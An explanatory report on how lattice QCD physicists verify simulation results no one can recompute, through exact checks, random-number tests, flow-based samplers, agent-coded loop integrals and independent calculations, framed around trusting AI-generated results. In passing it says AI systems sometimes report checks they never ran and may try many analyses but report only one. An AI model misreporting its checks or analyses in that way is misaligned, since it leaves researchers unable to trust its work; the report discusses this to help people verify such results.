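# Verifying AI-generated scientific results that no human can recompute: what lattice gauge theory shows

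## Why no one can redo these calculations

Lattice quantum chromodynamics, or lattice QCD, is a computer method for calculating the effects of the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons, neutrons and hundreds of shorter-lived particles, collectively called hadrons. The theory of this force, quantum chromodynamics, took shape in the early 1970s. It can be written in one line, but calculating the proton's mass from it is difficult. To do this, physicists replace space and time with a grid of points, generate random samples of the force field on the grid, and average over the samples. Early simulations took minutes on one machine, while the largest now use a dozen supercomputers. No one can check a simulation that large by working through it, yet particle physicists depend on the results whenever they compare theory with experiment.

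### Why pen and paper fail

QCD looks a lot like the theory of electromagnetism. Quarks carry a kind of charge, which physicists call colour, and particles called gluons transmit the force between them, as photons do between electric charges. Unlike photons, gluons carry the charge themselves, so they also act on one another. The field between a quark and an antiquark therefore bunches into a narrow tube instead of spreading out, and the pull stays constant however far apart the two are. Creutz, in *The Early Days of Lattice Gauge Theory*, puts that pull at about 14 tons. This is the accepted picture of confinement, the fact that experimenters have never found a quark on its own.

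The usual pen-and-paper method is perturbation theory, which starts with particles that do not interact and adds corrections in powers of the coupling, a number that measures the strength of the force. For electromagnetism the coupling is about 1/137, so each round of corrections is much smaller than the last. An older theory of the nuclear force, written in terms of protons, neutrons and mesons, had a coupling of about 15, and its corrections were larger than the quantities they corrected. In QCD, the coupling depends on the energy. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer showed that it shrinks at high energies, a property known as asymptotic freedom, and perturbation theory works well there. At the much lower energies inside a proton, the coupling is large and perturbation theory is useless.

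Creutz points out that switching the coupling off leaves free quarks and gluons, with no protons or pions. Small corrections to that starting point never produce confinement, so a smaller coupling wouldn't fix this problem.

### Wilson's grid

Kenneth Wilson published a way around this in 1974. In *The Origins of Lattice Gauge Theory*, he recalls that he was eager to start on QCD but lacked the skills to work with it in its ordinary form, and that he knew from statistical mechanics how to handle theories on a lattice. Confinement, he says, was "nowhere in my thinking" when he began.

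Ukawa (2015), in *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD*, identifies three ideas in the construction. The first is to treat time as an imaginary number, which turns the oscillating sums of quantum theory into something like the weighted averages that describe a warm gas. The second is to replace continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid whose neighbouring points are separated by a distance $a$, called the lattice spacing. Waves shorter than $2a$ cannot exist on this grid, which removes the infinities that arise in continuum calculations. The third is to keep an exact symmetry of QCD, the freedom to choose the colour axes separately at every point. Wilson did this by putting the quarks on the points and placing a 3 × 3 matrix on each link between neighbouring points to record how the colour axes at one end relate to those at the other. One complete set of link matrices is called a gauge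 configuration and represents a single possible state of the gluon field over the whole grid.

Any observable $O$, such as one from which physicists can read off a particle's mass, is then an average over all configurations $U$:

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{1}{Z}\int dU\;O(U)\,e^{-S(U)}$$

The action $S(U)$ is a number the theory assigns to each configuration, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. When quarks are included, their effect also enters the weight.

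Wilson could evaluate this integral by hand only for a very strong coupling, where he showed that the theory confines quarks. By Ukawa's estimate, a coupling that strong corresponds to a grid spacing of about 0.5 femtometres (a femtometre, fm, is $10^{-15}$ m), while the proton's radius is only about 0.9 fm. Physicists want the answer at zero spacing because, as Creutz puts it, "space is not really meant to be a crystal." They therefore need results on much finer grids, where the integral still has to be evaluated.

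### Sampling instead of summing

Creutz works out how many terms it would take to evaluate the integral directly. A grid with ten points along each of its four directions has 10,000 points and 40,000 links. Eight real numbers specify the matrix on each link, so the integral has 320,000 dimensions. Trying just two values for each number would mean summing $2^{320{,}000}$ terms, or about $10^{96{,}329}$. A computer that had added one term every nanosecond since the universe began would have added only about $10^{27}$ of them.

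The sum can still be estimated because almost all of those terms contribute next to nothing. Creutz compares this to a glass of beer. Its atoms have an enormous number of possible arrangements, but a dozen typical glasses are enough to learn everything important about beer. The Monte Carlo method finds typical configurations by starting from any configuration and making small random changes. In the simplest version, the program proposes a new value for one link and computes the change in the action, $\Delta S$. If the action goes down, it keeps the new value. If the action goes up, it keeps the new value with probability $e^{-\Delta S}$. After enough sweeps through the grid, each configuration appears with probability proportional to its weight $e^{-S}$.

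In 1979, Michael Creutz, Laurence Jacobs and Claudio Rebbi ran Monte Carlo simulations of a toy theory whose links take only the values plus and minus one. Creutz then moved to SU(2), a simpler relative of QCD with two colours and no quarks. His 1980 paper, *Monte Carlo study of quantized SU(2) gauge theory*, used grids of up to 10,000 points and found evidence that confinement and asymptotic freedom occur in the same theory, which nobody had been able to show by hand.

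These calculations were once small enough for one person to know thoroughly. *Numerical Techniques for Lattice Gauge Theories* (Creutz, 1981) includes a complete program for SU(2) that takes up about three pages. The program sweeps thirty times through a 10,000-point grid in just under 200 seconds on a CDC 7600, a large computer of the period, and prints one average after each sweep. The average climbs for the first few sweeps and then hovers around 0.33. A patient reader could read every line and run it again. A contributor to *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022) remembers getting a printed copy of Creutz's code and then working on a 6 × 6 × 12 × 18 grid with so few configurations that the group joked about knowing each one by name.

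### How the error shrinks

With $N$ configurations $U_1,\dots,U_N$ drawn in this way, the integral becomes a plain average:

$$\langle O\rangle\approx\overline{O}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}O(U_i)$$

The weight $e^{-S}$ has dropped out because the sampling already accounts for it. Now suppose that $O$ varies from one configuration to the next with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the configurations are independent. Variances of independent numbers add, so the sum has variance $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, which leaves

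$$\mathrm{Var}(\overline{O})=\frac{\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \text{statistical error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many configurations, and one more decimal digit takes a hundred times as many.

In practice the configurations are not quite independent, because each one starts from its predecessor. Lepage, in *Lattice QCD for Novices*, advises discarding the first batch and then keeping only one configuration every so many sweeps. For the simple algorithm the required gap grows as $1/a^2$, so a finer grid needs more sweeps between useful samples, in addition to having more links to update in each sweep.

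Lepage also raises the obvious way to measure the statistical error, which is to run the entire calculation a hundred times with different random numbers and look at the scatter. He calls this "exceedingly expensive" and recommends the bootstrap, which draws at random from the $N$ measurements already in hand, with repeats allowed, to make imitation data sets, and checks how much the answer varies among them. So even the people who produced a lattice result don't normally repeat the calculation to see how much the answer would change. The formula covers only the error from a finite number of samples, and more configurations don't correct the errors from a grid that is too coarse or a box that is too small.

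### One modern grid

*BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) lists the grids used to calculate the strong force's effect on the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. The finest grid has 128 × 128 × 128 × 192 points spaced 0.0483 fm apart, which makes a box about 6 fm wide.

| | Creutz's 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 grid, with SU(3) links | The 128 × 128 × 128 × 192 grid |
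|---|---|---|
| Points | 10,000 | 403 million |
| Links | 40,000 | 1.6 billion |
| Real numbers per configuration | 320,000 | 12.9 billion |

Reading out a single configuration at one number per second would take about 400 years. The collaboration generated 2,792 configurations at one setting of the quark masses and 2,225 at another. Each set of configurations made with the same settings is called an ensemble. If the 2,792 configurations were independent, the statistical error would be about $\sigma/53$. The collaboration also used ensembles at six coarser lattice spacings to get the same result.

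Much of the computation goes into handling the quarks. A computer can't store quark fields as ordinary numbers, so physicists do that part of the integral analytically, which leaves a weight in which every link affects every other. The standard algorithm, hybrid Monte Carlo, changes all the links together in many small steps. Each step requires solving a system of linear equations with more than a billion unknowns on this grid.

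Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues (2024) report in *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* that the simulations at this one spacing took nearly as much computing as the group's entire previous calculation, from 2020. They list thirteen supercomputers in Europe and Australia in their acknowledgements.

### Four meanings of "redo"

Whether anyone can redo such a calculation depends on what the word means, and people tend to slide between at least four meanings.

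No one can follow the calculation by hand, and faster computers will not change that. A physicist can read the code and derive the equations it is supposed to solve, but cannot check that each of the billions of numbers in the run came out as it should.

Rerunning the same code is possible, but almost no one can afford the computing time. Boccaletti and colleagues offer their code on request, subject to export controls, but whoever receives it still needs access to supercomputers. A rerun would catch a hardware fault or a mislabelled file, but it would reproduce any mistake in the program. The group has also published the data for its continuum extrapolations, the fits that extend results at several lattice spacings to zero spacing. Outsiders can repeat those fits without running any simulations, but this tests only the last stage of the work.

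Repeating a calculation with newly written code takes years of skilled labour as well as computer time. Because the code is new, there is no particular reason for a programming mistake in the first calculation to appear in the second. A few collaborations in the world have the staff and computer time to do this for the most demanding quantities.

**Reaching the quantity by another method** sometimes takes little work, sometimes takes a lot, and sometimes is impossible because no other method exists. Ukawa describes a lucky case. Before turning to QCD, Wilson worked on the Kondo problem, which concerns magnetic impurities in metals, and computed a number as 0.1032 with an estimated error of 0.0005. Six years later other physicists solved the problem exactly and found 0.102676, about one error bar away. No one has an exact solution of QCD that could check results for the proton in the same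 way. For some quantities, including the muon one, laboratory measurements can stand in for a second method.

The claim that no one can redo these calculations is strictly true only of working through them by hand. But that is how most people imagine a scientist verifying a result, and lattice physicists have had to manage without it.

### Why a proof is different

Mathematics has a way to verify results that lattice QCD lacks. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so explicitly that a small program, the kernel, can check it line by line. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long the search took, or whether any human finds the argument illuminating.

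In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, used Lean to prove a version of problem 124 on the list of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is, roughly, to determine when every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers. The search took about six hours, and Lean checked the proof in about a minute. The proof was correct, but mathematicians soon noticed that the formal statement was easier than the question Erdős and three colleagues had posed in 1996. The only thing people had to check for themselves was whether that statement, a few lines long, meant what they thought it did.

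A lattice result, by contrast, has no list of steps for a kernel to accept or reject. Boccaletti and colleagues give theirs as 715.1 ± 3.4, in units of $10^{-10}$, and no one can tell from the digits where they came from. A formal proof that the code implements its equations correctly would be worth having, but it wouldn't establish the result, which also depends on random sampling and on judgements about which fits to trust. A full check would also take about as much work as the original calculation, whereas checking a proof takes far less work than finding it.

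### What counts as an AI-generated result

Many of the results that AI systems now produce are like those of lattice gauge theory. They are fitted parameters, simulated quantities or measured effects that rest on a lot of code and have no proof. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI gives physicists answers that they can't or don't understand. If understanding means following every step, physicists have been in that position with their own simulations for decades.

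In this report, a result is AI-generated if an AI system wrote the code, ran the analysis, or chose the method. Drafting the text of the paper doesn't count. The paper by Boccaletti and colleagues lists who did jobs like these. Four people developed the code, two ran the simulations and managed the data, and six worked out the analysis strategy, among other jobs. The distinction matters because each job can go wrong in a different way. The code can contain a bug. The system can try twenty analyses and report only one. A badly chosen method can give the wrong answer even when the code is correct and every analysis is reported.

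In the lattice case, a person behind each job can at least explain it when challenged. When research agents (AI systems that plan and carry out research steps, including writing and running code) do all three jobs, there may be no such person. Lattice physicists came to trust numbers they could not recompute by relying on other evidence: exact checks, independent codes, itemised errors, blind analysis, panel averages and comparison with measurement. How much of that evidence still justifies belief when an AI system has produced the number, and perhaps the checks as well?

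## Exact relations that any correct calculation must satisfy

Anyone can check the last digit of 4,817 × 293 without working out the rest. Since 7 × 3 = 21, the product must end in 1. An answer that ends in any other digit is wrong, though one that ends in 1 may still be wrong elsewhere. Lattice physicists have many relations of this kind, called exact checks, which any correct calculation satisfies whatever its final answer. Most take almost no computation compared with the simulation itself, and they apply equally to code written by a person or an AI system.

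### Hybrid Monte Carlo

One of the best exact checks comes from Hybrid Monte Carlo, the algorithm that generates most gauge configurations by updating all the links together. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth published it in 1987, and Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for lattice QCD*, still describe it as the workhorse of the field.

The algorithm treats the gauge field as if it were a mechanical system. One update goes like this:

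1. Give every link variable a momentum $\pi$, drawn at random from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one.
2. Compute an energy $H(\pi,U)=\tfrac12\pi^2+S(U)$, where $\pi^2$ is summed over all the momenta and the action $S(U)$ plays the part of potential energy.
3. Let the system move. The momenta change the links, and the slope of $S$ changes the momenta. The program follows this motion in many small steps and arrives at new values $\pi'$ and $U'$.
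4. Compute the change in energy, $\Delta H=H(\pi',U')-H(\pi,U)$.
5. Accept the new configuration with probability $\min(1,e^{-\Delta H})$. Otherwise keep the old one and count it again.
6. Discard the momenta and start over.

Perfectly calculated motion would conserve $H$, so the program would accept every proposal. Finite steps make $H$ drift a little, and step 5 corrects for the drift exactly. The step size therefore affects how fast the simulation runs but not the averages it converges to.

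The correction works only if the motion is reversible and preserves volume, as *Numerical integrators for the Hybrid Monte Carlo method* (2014) sets out. The motion is reversible if the program gets back to where it started when it flips the sign of every momentum at the end and runs again. The motion preserves volume if a small region of starting points stays the same size as it moves, even if its shape changes.

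Those two properties also give the exact check. In equilibrium, the starting points have probability $e^{-H(\pi,U)}/Z_H$, where $Z_H$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The average of $e^{-\Delta H}$ over all proposals, including rejected ones, is then

$$\langle e^{-\Delta H}\rangle=\frac{1}{Z_H}\int d\pi\,dU\;e^{-H(\pi,U)}\,e^{-H(\pi',U')+H(\pi,U)}=\frac{1}{Z_H}\int d\pi\,dU\;e^{-H(\pi',U')}$$

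The starting energy has cancelled. Because the motion is reversible, each endpoint comes from exactly one starting point, so integrating over all starting points covers all endpoints once. Because it preserves volume, $d\pi\,dU=d\pi'\,dU'$. This leaves

$$\langle e^{-\Delta H}\rangle=\frac{1}{Z_H}\int d\pi'\,dU'\;e^{-H(\pi',U')}=\frac{Z_H}{Z_H}=1$$

A checker can use this result without knowing $Z_H$ or anything about protons. The program already computes $\Delta H$ at every update, so the check adds almost no computation.

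### What a value of 0.97 ± 0.01 would reveal

A result of 0.97 ± 0.01 is three standard errors from 1. A correct program would produce a deviation at least this large by chance in about one run in 370.

The program could still be correct. The simulation may not have reached equilibrium, or the error bar may be too small because successive updates are correlated. The average can also come out low if a short run misses rare trajectories with a large negative $\Delta H$, which can contribute much of it. A longer run would settle these cases, and if the average stays at 0.97, there is probably a bug. The program might draw the momenta from a bell curve of the wrong width, or its equation solver might reuse earlier solutions in a way that makes the motion irreversible. Shrinking the steps can hide the bug, because $\Delta H$ then stays close to zero and the average close to 1 whether or not the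 momenta are right.

No one can tell from the number where the bug is, or how far it has shifted the proton's mass. The error bar matters as much as the average, since 0.97 ± 0.05 would be no evidence of a problem.

Programmers also test reversibility directly by running a trajectory forwards, flipping the momenta, running it back and comparing the result with the starting point. In exact arithmetic the two would be identical, but computers round their numbers, and the rounding errors grow because the motion is chaotic. Checking even this exact relation therefore requires some judgement about tolerances. *Instability in the Molecular Dynamics Step of Hybrid Monte Carlo* states that no one can say in a fully quantitative way how much precision is enough. It recommends making each part of the program as nearly reversible as practical and confirming that the errors grow at the expected rate.

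### Symmetries and solvable cases

Other checks apply to the quantities physicists measure on the configurations. In QCD, physicists can choose the colour axes separately at every grid point, so a program can pick a random matrix $g(x)$ for each point and replace every link $U_\mu(x)$ with $g(x)\,U_\mu(x)\,g(x+\hat\mu)^\dagger$, where $x+\hat\mu$ is the neighbouring point. This changes almost every stored number, but any physical observable must stay the same, up to rounding. One example is the trace of a plaquette, the product of the four links around a small square. Singha, Finkenrath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multilevel Plaquette-Space Sampling for Lattice Gauge Theories with Local Constraint Solves* that the factors of $g$ cancel in pairs around the loop and the trace is unchanged. If the code has paired a link with the wrong neighbour, the factors don't cancel and the answer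 changes.

Another check sets every link to the identity matrix, which switches off the strong force. The quarks then move freely, so the code's output can be compared with a textbook formula for how they travel across the grid. This tests the equation solver, the boundary conditions and the signs. It can't test any code that multiplies the field strength, because the field strength is zero.

The most demanding checks use interacting models that physicists have solved exactly. In 1992, one such check exposed an error that everyone's other tests had missed.

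### Good generators, wrong answers

A computer uses a formula to calculate each "random" number from earlier ones. Until 1992, according to *Random Number Generators* (2009), everybody trusted formulas that had passed a standard set of statistical tests.

*The Bias of Random-Number Generators*, in Science News, describes a test by Alan Ferrenberg, a physicist at the University of Georgia. He was preparing to simulate the three-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. The three-dimensional model had no known exact solution, so he first tried his method on the two-dimensional model, which has one. He used a new algorithm by Ulli Wolff, which flips whole clusters of magnets at once, with a well-regarded modern random-number generator, and got the wrong result. An older generator with known defects came much closer.

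Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong reported the problem in *Monte Carlo simulations* (1992). According to Duncan Murdoch's newsgroup reply on *Nonrandom Random Numbers?* (1993), they tested five generators on a 16 × 16 grid, with five to ten runs of ten million updates each. The table shows how far the results from three of these generators were from the exact answer, in standard errors.

| Generator | Wolff algorithm | Swendsen–Wang algorithm (also flips clusters) | Metropolis algorithm (one magnet at a time) |
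|---|---|---|---|
| Older linear congruential | within 1 | acceptable | more than 13 |
| Shift register R250 | between 3 and 100 | 6 | acceptable |
| Subtract-with-carry | between 3 and 100 | 4 | acceptable |

Each of the three generators gave biased results with at least one algorithm, and no algorithm avoided bias with all three. The paper concluded that physicists have to test each algorithm together with the generator they intend to use, whatever tests the generator has already passed. With Wolff's algorithm the biases were only about one part in 10,000, so physicists would have had little reason to suspect them without an exact answer for comparison. James (1993) remarked in *Good Generators Give Wrong Answers* that confidence in such results had rested "mainly on the absence of counterexamples".

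Coddington (1993), in *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation*, repeated the test with 25 runs per generator and a fixed rule for failure. A truly random generator would fail on each measure less than one time in a thousand. Many widely used generators failed, the worst of them after about an hour on a workstation. Coddington also disputed that the 1992 generators had ever deserved to be called good. Critics had already found fault with shift registers, and nobody had published statistical tests of the subtract-with-carry type, so on that view physicists had partly been relying on reputation. For one generator, Coddington found a much smaller error in the energy on a 128 × 128 grid, so a small test problem can reveal more than a large one.

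Mertens and Bauke explained the mechanism only in 2004, in *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators*. The formulas computed each new number from too few earlier ones, which left too little randomness for the cluster algorithms.

An exact relation doesn't always require an exact solution. In the Ising model, let $\Delta S$ be the change in the action if any one magnet flipped. Flipping it pairs up all the configurations one to one, so the same cancellation as in the Hybrid Monte Carlo derivation gives $\langle e^{-\Delta S}\rangle=1$ in any number of dimensions. In *A new test for random number generators*, Ballesteros and Martín-Mayor used relations of this general type, called Schwinger–Dyson equations, and found that they were sensitive to bad random numbers in both two and three dimensions.

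### An untrusted generator with a trusted test

Step 5 of Hybrid Monte Carlo doesn't depend on the proposals coming from mechanical motion. Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan (2019), in *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory*, let a neural network make them instead. Their network turns simple random numbers into whole configurations through a chain of invertible functions, so the program can calculate the exact probability density $q(U)$ with which the network produces any configuration $U$. The correct density is $p(U)=e^{-S(U)}/Z$. If the current configuration is $U$ and the network proposes $U'$, the program accepts with probability

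$$A(U\to U')=\min\left(1,\;\frac{q(U)}{p(U)}\,\frac{p(U')}{q(U')}\right)$$

The unknown $Z$ cancels in the ratio. To see why this gives the right answer, multiply the probability of being at $U$, the probability of proposing $U'$ and the probability of accepting it:

$$p(U)\,q(U')\,A(U\to U')=\min\big[\,p(U)\,q(U'),\;p(U')\,q(U)\,\big]$$

Swapping $U$ and $U'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Once the configurations follow $p$, moves from $U$ to $U'$ are therefore as frequent as moves from $U'$ to $U$, so the configurations continue to follow $p$.

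A long enough run would converge to the correct averages even if the network were badly trained or an unsupervised AI agent had designed it. Physicists do have to trust the code that computes $S$, $q$ and $A$, but that is much easier than trusting the network.

Poor proposals make the calculation slower. Suppose the network's distribution is slightly wrong in every small patch of the grid, so that each patch multiplies the fraction of useful samples by 0.99. With 100 patches, 37% of the samples are useful. With 1,000 patches, about 1 in 23,000 are. *Stochastic Path Sampler For Lattice Field Theory* (2026) reports this kind of exponential decline on grids of 128 to 512 points. If the fitted trend continued to 10,000 points, the size of Creutz's grid in 1980, only about one sample in 60,000 would be useful. In Iso and Wang's tests (*Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by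 scale*, 2026), the useful fraction fell rapidly as the grid grew and was below one in a thousand at 64 × 64.

That failure is easy to see, but a worse one occurs when the network can't propose every configuration that $p$ allows, which is the formula's only condition. Gauge configurations fall into classes called topological sectors, and a network may never produce some of them. The program can't reject or reweight configurations that the network never proposes, so the acceptance rate looks normal while the averages are wrong. Hybrid Monte Carlo has a similar weakness, since on fine grids it can get stuck in one sector for a very long time. The check $\langle e^{-\Delta H}\rangle=1$ doesn't detect this, because it also holds within a single sector.

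These samplers have not yet replaced the older algorithm. Kanwar and colleagues write that, as of late 2025, no machine-learning method of this exact kind was the default in large lattice QCD calculations. Wenger (2026), in *Machine learning for four-dimensional SU(3) lattice gauge theories*, says the original approach is very challenging to scale up to four dimensions, large volumes and fine spacings at once. The most promising variant he describes alternates neural layers with ordinary Monte Carlo updates. It has reached a grid with 34 points along each side, or 1.3 million in total, which is about one three-hundredth of the large grid described earlier. Many tests are far smaller. For example, *Flow-Based Global Proposals for Monte Carlo Sampling in SU(2) Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026) uses a two-dimensional 8 × 8 grid.

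### Claude agents and loop integrals

Most research has no acceptance formula that turns untrusted proposals into exact results. Perturbation theory comes closer than most because its intermediate results must satisfy many relations. In *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, Lundstrum (2026) used these relations to check calculations coded by agents running Anthropic's Claude models.

Lattice physicists need these calculations to finish their own. For weak decays of particles such as kaons, the simulation supplies the low-energy part and perturbation theory supplies the high-energy part. The two use different conventions for removing infinities, so physicists need conversion factors between them. Computing the factors means evaluating Feynman diagrams, and each closed loop in a diagram adds an integral over all possible momenta. The integrals diverge in four dimensions, so physicists work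 in $4-2\epsilon$ dimensions, where the infinities appear as poles such as $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\epsilon^2$. They subtract the poles with extra terms, called counterterms, and then let $\epsilon$ go to zero. The lattice calculation uses the finite part that remains.

To avoid reading most of the code, Lundstrum broke the work into small blocks that could each be tested separately. For example, Claude had to reproduce a few reductions that Lundstrum had done by hand before it applied the same code to everything else. Established programs did as much of the algebra as possible, but Claude kept trying to write its own versions of their functions and needed regular reminders to look for existing ones first.

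The first calculation had twelve one-loop diagrams. Lundstrum kept the gauge parameter $\xi$ as a symbol throughout. This parameter is an arbitrary choice that physicists make in order to write down the gluon's propagation, so no physical result can depend on it. Individual diagrams do depend on it, and a wrong sign in one of them usually spoils the cancellation in the sum. Lundstrum applied four checks:

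- The $\xi$-dependent pole had to match the known correction for the external quarks.
- Once that correction was removed, the remaining poles had to be independent of $\xi$.
- Terms containing the external momenta could have no pole.
- The poles had to agree with published values.

Each of these checks turned up problems. Claude had used four-dimensional algebra in some steps and the $4-2\epsilon$-dimensional version in others. It had treated the matrix $\gamma_5$, which distinguishes left-handed from right-handed quarks, inconsistently. It had also applied rearrangements called Fierz transformations before it was told to, although they hold exactly only in four dimensions. Lundstrum attributes all of these problems to assumptions Claude made when the instructions were too loose, and reports very few of the typing and algebra slips that people make. Each step could look reasonable on its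 own, but combining them caused problems. After Lundstrum fixed these, the results agreed completely, at the first comparison, with those of a collaborator who had done the same calculation without Claude.

The second calculation had two loops and was much harder. It concerns $\epsilon_K$, a measure of a small difference between matter and antimatter in kaons. According to the full account, *Two-loop RI/SMOM-MS matching factors for the renormalization of bi-local operators* (Lundstrum, 2026), Lundstrum generated all of the code by prompting Claude Fable 5.1, supervising closely and dictating the strategy.

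Here the poles again had to be independent of $\xi$. Terms like $\ln(p^2)/\epsilon$, where $p$ is an external momentum, had to cancel once the one-loop counterterms were included. This is because the infinities arise when points in space and time approach each other, so local counterterms must be able to remove them, and no local counterterm contains a logarithm of momentum. The $1/\epsilon^2$ poles had to equal the values that follow from the one-loop results through the renormalisation group equations, which describe how a theory changes with energy scale. All these relations held. The new $1/\epsilon$ poles, which the one-loop results don't determine, matched previously published values.

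The finite parts have fewer relations to satisfy. One is that they can grow no faster than the square of the charm quark's mass. When they appeared to break this rule, Lundstrum found that Claude had used two different symbols for the charm mass in different groups of diagrams. Another check swapped quarks and momenta between related diagrams. With all external momenta set to zero, the finite parts reproduced published results exactly.

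That last comparison is reassuring, but the lattice calculation needs the factors at non-zero momentum. To check those, Lundstrum made the charm mass very large, with its square up to 150 times the square of the momentum scale, and confirmed that the numbers approached the zero-momentum results. In the lattice calculation, this ratio is between 0.19 and 1.13. The same code runs in both cases, so an error that appears only at the smaller ratios is unlikely, but these comparisons wouldn't rule one out. The collaborator's separate calculation covered only one loop.

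As an experiment, Lundstrum also gave a fresh agent the instructions and code from the one-loop project and asked for conversion factors relevant to neutrinoless double beta decay, a hypothetical nuclear process. The poles agreed with published ones on the first attempt, and the work took a few hours. This suggests that an agent can reuse a tested procedure on a closely related problem. But in all three projects, a physicist who knew which relations had to hold chose the checks. An agent working alone would have to choose them itself, and AI systems sometimes report checks they never ran.

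### Errors that pass every check

If a programmer enters the wrong quark mass in a lattice simulation, the average of $e^{-\Delta H}$ is still 1, the trajectories are still reversible, and the observables are still gauge invariant, because the simulation is a correct calculation for a different quark mass. Similarly, the AI system Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 was valid, but for an easier statement.

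Errors can also preserve the symmetries. A program that multiplies links around a 1 × 2 rectangle instead of a 1 × 1 square still passes the gauge test, because the factors of $g$ cancel around any closed loop. A missing overall factor of two passes any check that only requires terms to cancel, because terms that sum to zero still do so when they are all halved.

Lundstrum's two-loop calculation shows how easily an error could pass these checks. Some of the quantities in it exist only away from four dimensions, and physicists have more than one convention for handling them. Converting to the convention used in the published results shifts some of the finite parts by a constant times the charm mass squared. Anyone who forgot the shift would still have $\xi$-independent poles, no stray logarithms, the right $1/\epsilon^2$ terms and the right scaling with the charm mass, but the conversion factors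 would be wrong for the lattice calculation that used them. Lundstrum included the shift and could confirm it against the published zero-momentum results. That comparison would not have been possible for a quantity that nobody had calculated before.

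## Independent codes and second calculations

A missing factor of two can pass every exact check, but it shows up when someone else calculates the same quantity and gets a number twice as large. Lattice physicists therefore put more trust in a number that two groups have calculated separately. A second calculation exposes only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first, so the amount of added trust depends on what the two calculations have in common.

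### Degrees of independence

The quickest second calculation reuses the gauge configurations and replaces only the code that computes quantities from them. Both programs then work on the same random samples, so their outputs should agree to within rounding error. Changing more of the calculation tests more of it, but the results are then expected to agree less closely.

| What changes | What the two calculations still share | How closely they should agree |
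|---|---|---|
| The measurement code | Configurations, grid, and usually conventions | To rounding, about one part in $10^{12}$ |
| The configurations too | The equations on the grid | Within statistical errors |
| The way of putting quarks on the grid | Experimental inputs, and often the analysis method | Within the combined errors, and only at zero spacing |
| The group and the method | QCD itself, and any published numbers both groups use | Within the combined errors |

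Suppose two groups work with separate configurations and report errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The difference between their results has a standard error of

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

If two independent results each have a 1% error, their difference is uncertain by 1.4%. A bug that shifts one result by 1% would go unnoticed because it moves the difference by only 0.7 standard errors. The shift would have to exceed 4% to stand out at three standard errors. Comparing two measurement codes on the same configurations would reveal a shift of one part in a billion, but it would not reveal a fault in the configurations, which would affect both codes.

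A new code should first reproduce an old code's results on a few shared configurations, and only then go on to new ones.

### Universality

Two groups that put quarks on the grid differently are solving different equations. To see why their answers should still agree in the end, consider two ways of estimating the slope of a function $f$ from its values at grid points a distance $a$ apart:

$$\frac{f(x+a)-f(x)}{a}=f'(x)+\frac{a}{2}f''(x)+\dots$$

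$$\frac{f(x+a)-f(x-a)}{2a}=f'(x)+\frac{a^2}{6}f'''(x)+\dots$$

For $f(x)=e^x$ at $x=0$, the true slope is 1. The formulas give:

| Spacing $a$ | One-sided formula | Two-sided formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.297 | 1.042 |
| 0.1 | 1.052 | 1.0017 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.00002 |

At any finite spacing both are wrong, by different amounts, and they meet at zero spacing.

Quantum field theory makes this harder, because waves only a few grid spacings long affect everything else, and their influence doesn't simply fade as the grid gets finer. Wilson's work on the renormalisation group explains why this isn't fatal. At long distances, almost the entire effect of the short waves is to change the values of the coupling and the quark masses. Physicists have to tune those numbers anyway, by requiring that a few hadron masses match experiment. After the tuning, what remains of the grid shrinks as a power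 of $a$, so a quantity $Q$ behaves roughly like

$$Q(a)=Q(0)+c_1a+c_2a^2+\dots$$

The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the choice of grid equations, but $Q(0)$ does not. Physicists call this universality. It requires the grid equations to describe the same particles, link only nearby points, and have the same symmetries in the limit.

For quarks the choice of equations is a real one, because the obvious equation fails. The two-sided formula replaces a quark's momentum $p$ with $\sin(pa)/a$, which is zero at $p=0$, as it should be, but also at $p=\pi/a$. Each of the four directions doubles the number of particles this way, and a physicist who wanted one quark gets sixteen. There are several remedies:

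- Wilson added a term $(1-\cos pa)/a$. It is tiny for ordinary momenta but equals $2/a$ at $p=\pi/a$, so the unwanted quarks become infinitely heavy as the spacing goes to zero. The term spoils chiral symmetry, which relates left-handed and right-handed quarks, and it brings in errors proportional to $a$ unless physicists add further corrections.
- Staggered quarks spread the components of each quark over neighbouring points. This leaves four quarks instead of sixteen, and the simulation takes the fourth root of their combined weight to get one.
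- Domain-wall quarks live in an extra fifth dimension, with left-handed and right-handed ones on opposite walls. Chiral symmetry is then almost exact, but the computation costs far more.

In an invented example, one group calculates a quantity $Q$ and gets 1.08 at a spacing of 0.1 fm and 1.02 at 0.05 fm, while a second group, using different quarks, gets 0.950 and 0.9875. If the grid error is proportional to $a^2$, then $Q(0)=\tfrac13\,[4Q(0.05)-Q(0.1)]$, which is 1.00 for both groups. If the second group's program made every result 2% too small, its extrapolation would give 0.98. Agreement at zero spacing therefore tests the programs and the extrapolations together.

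Universality has good support, including proofs that hold order by order in perturbation theory, but no one has proved it for the full theory. The most disputed case is the fourth root, which Creutz has argued gives the wrong theory, but most lattice physicists disagree. Boccaletti and colleagues used staggered quarks for their muon result, so comparing it with results from other lattice versions of quarks tests the method as well as the programming.

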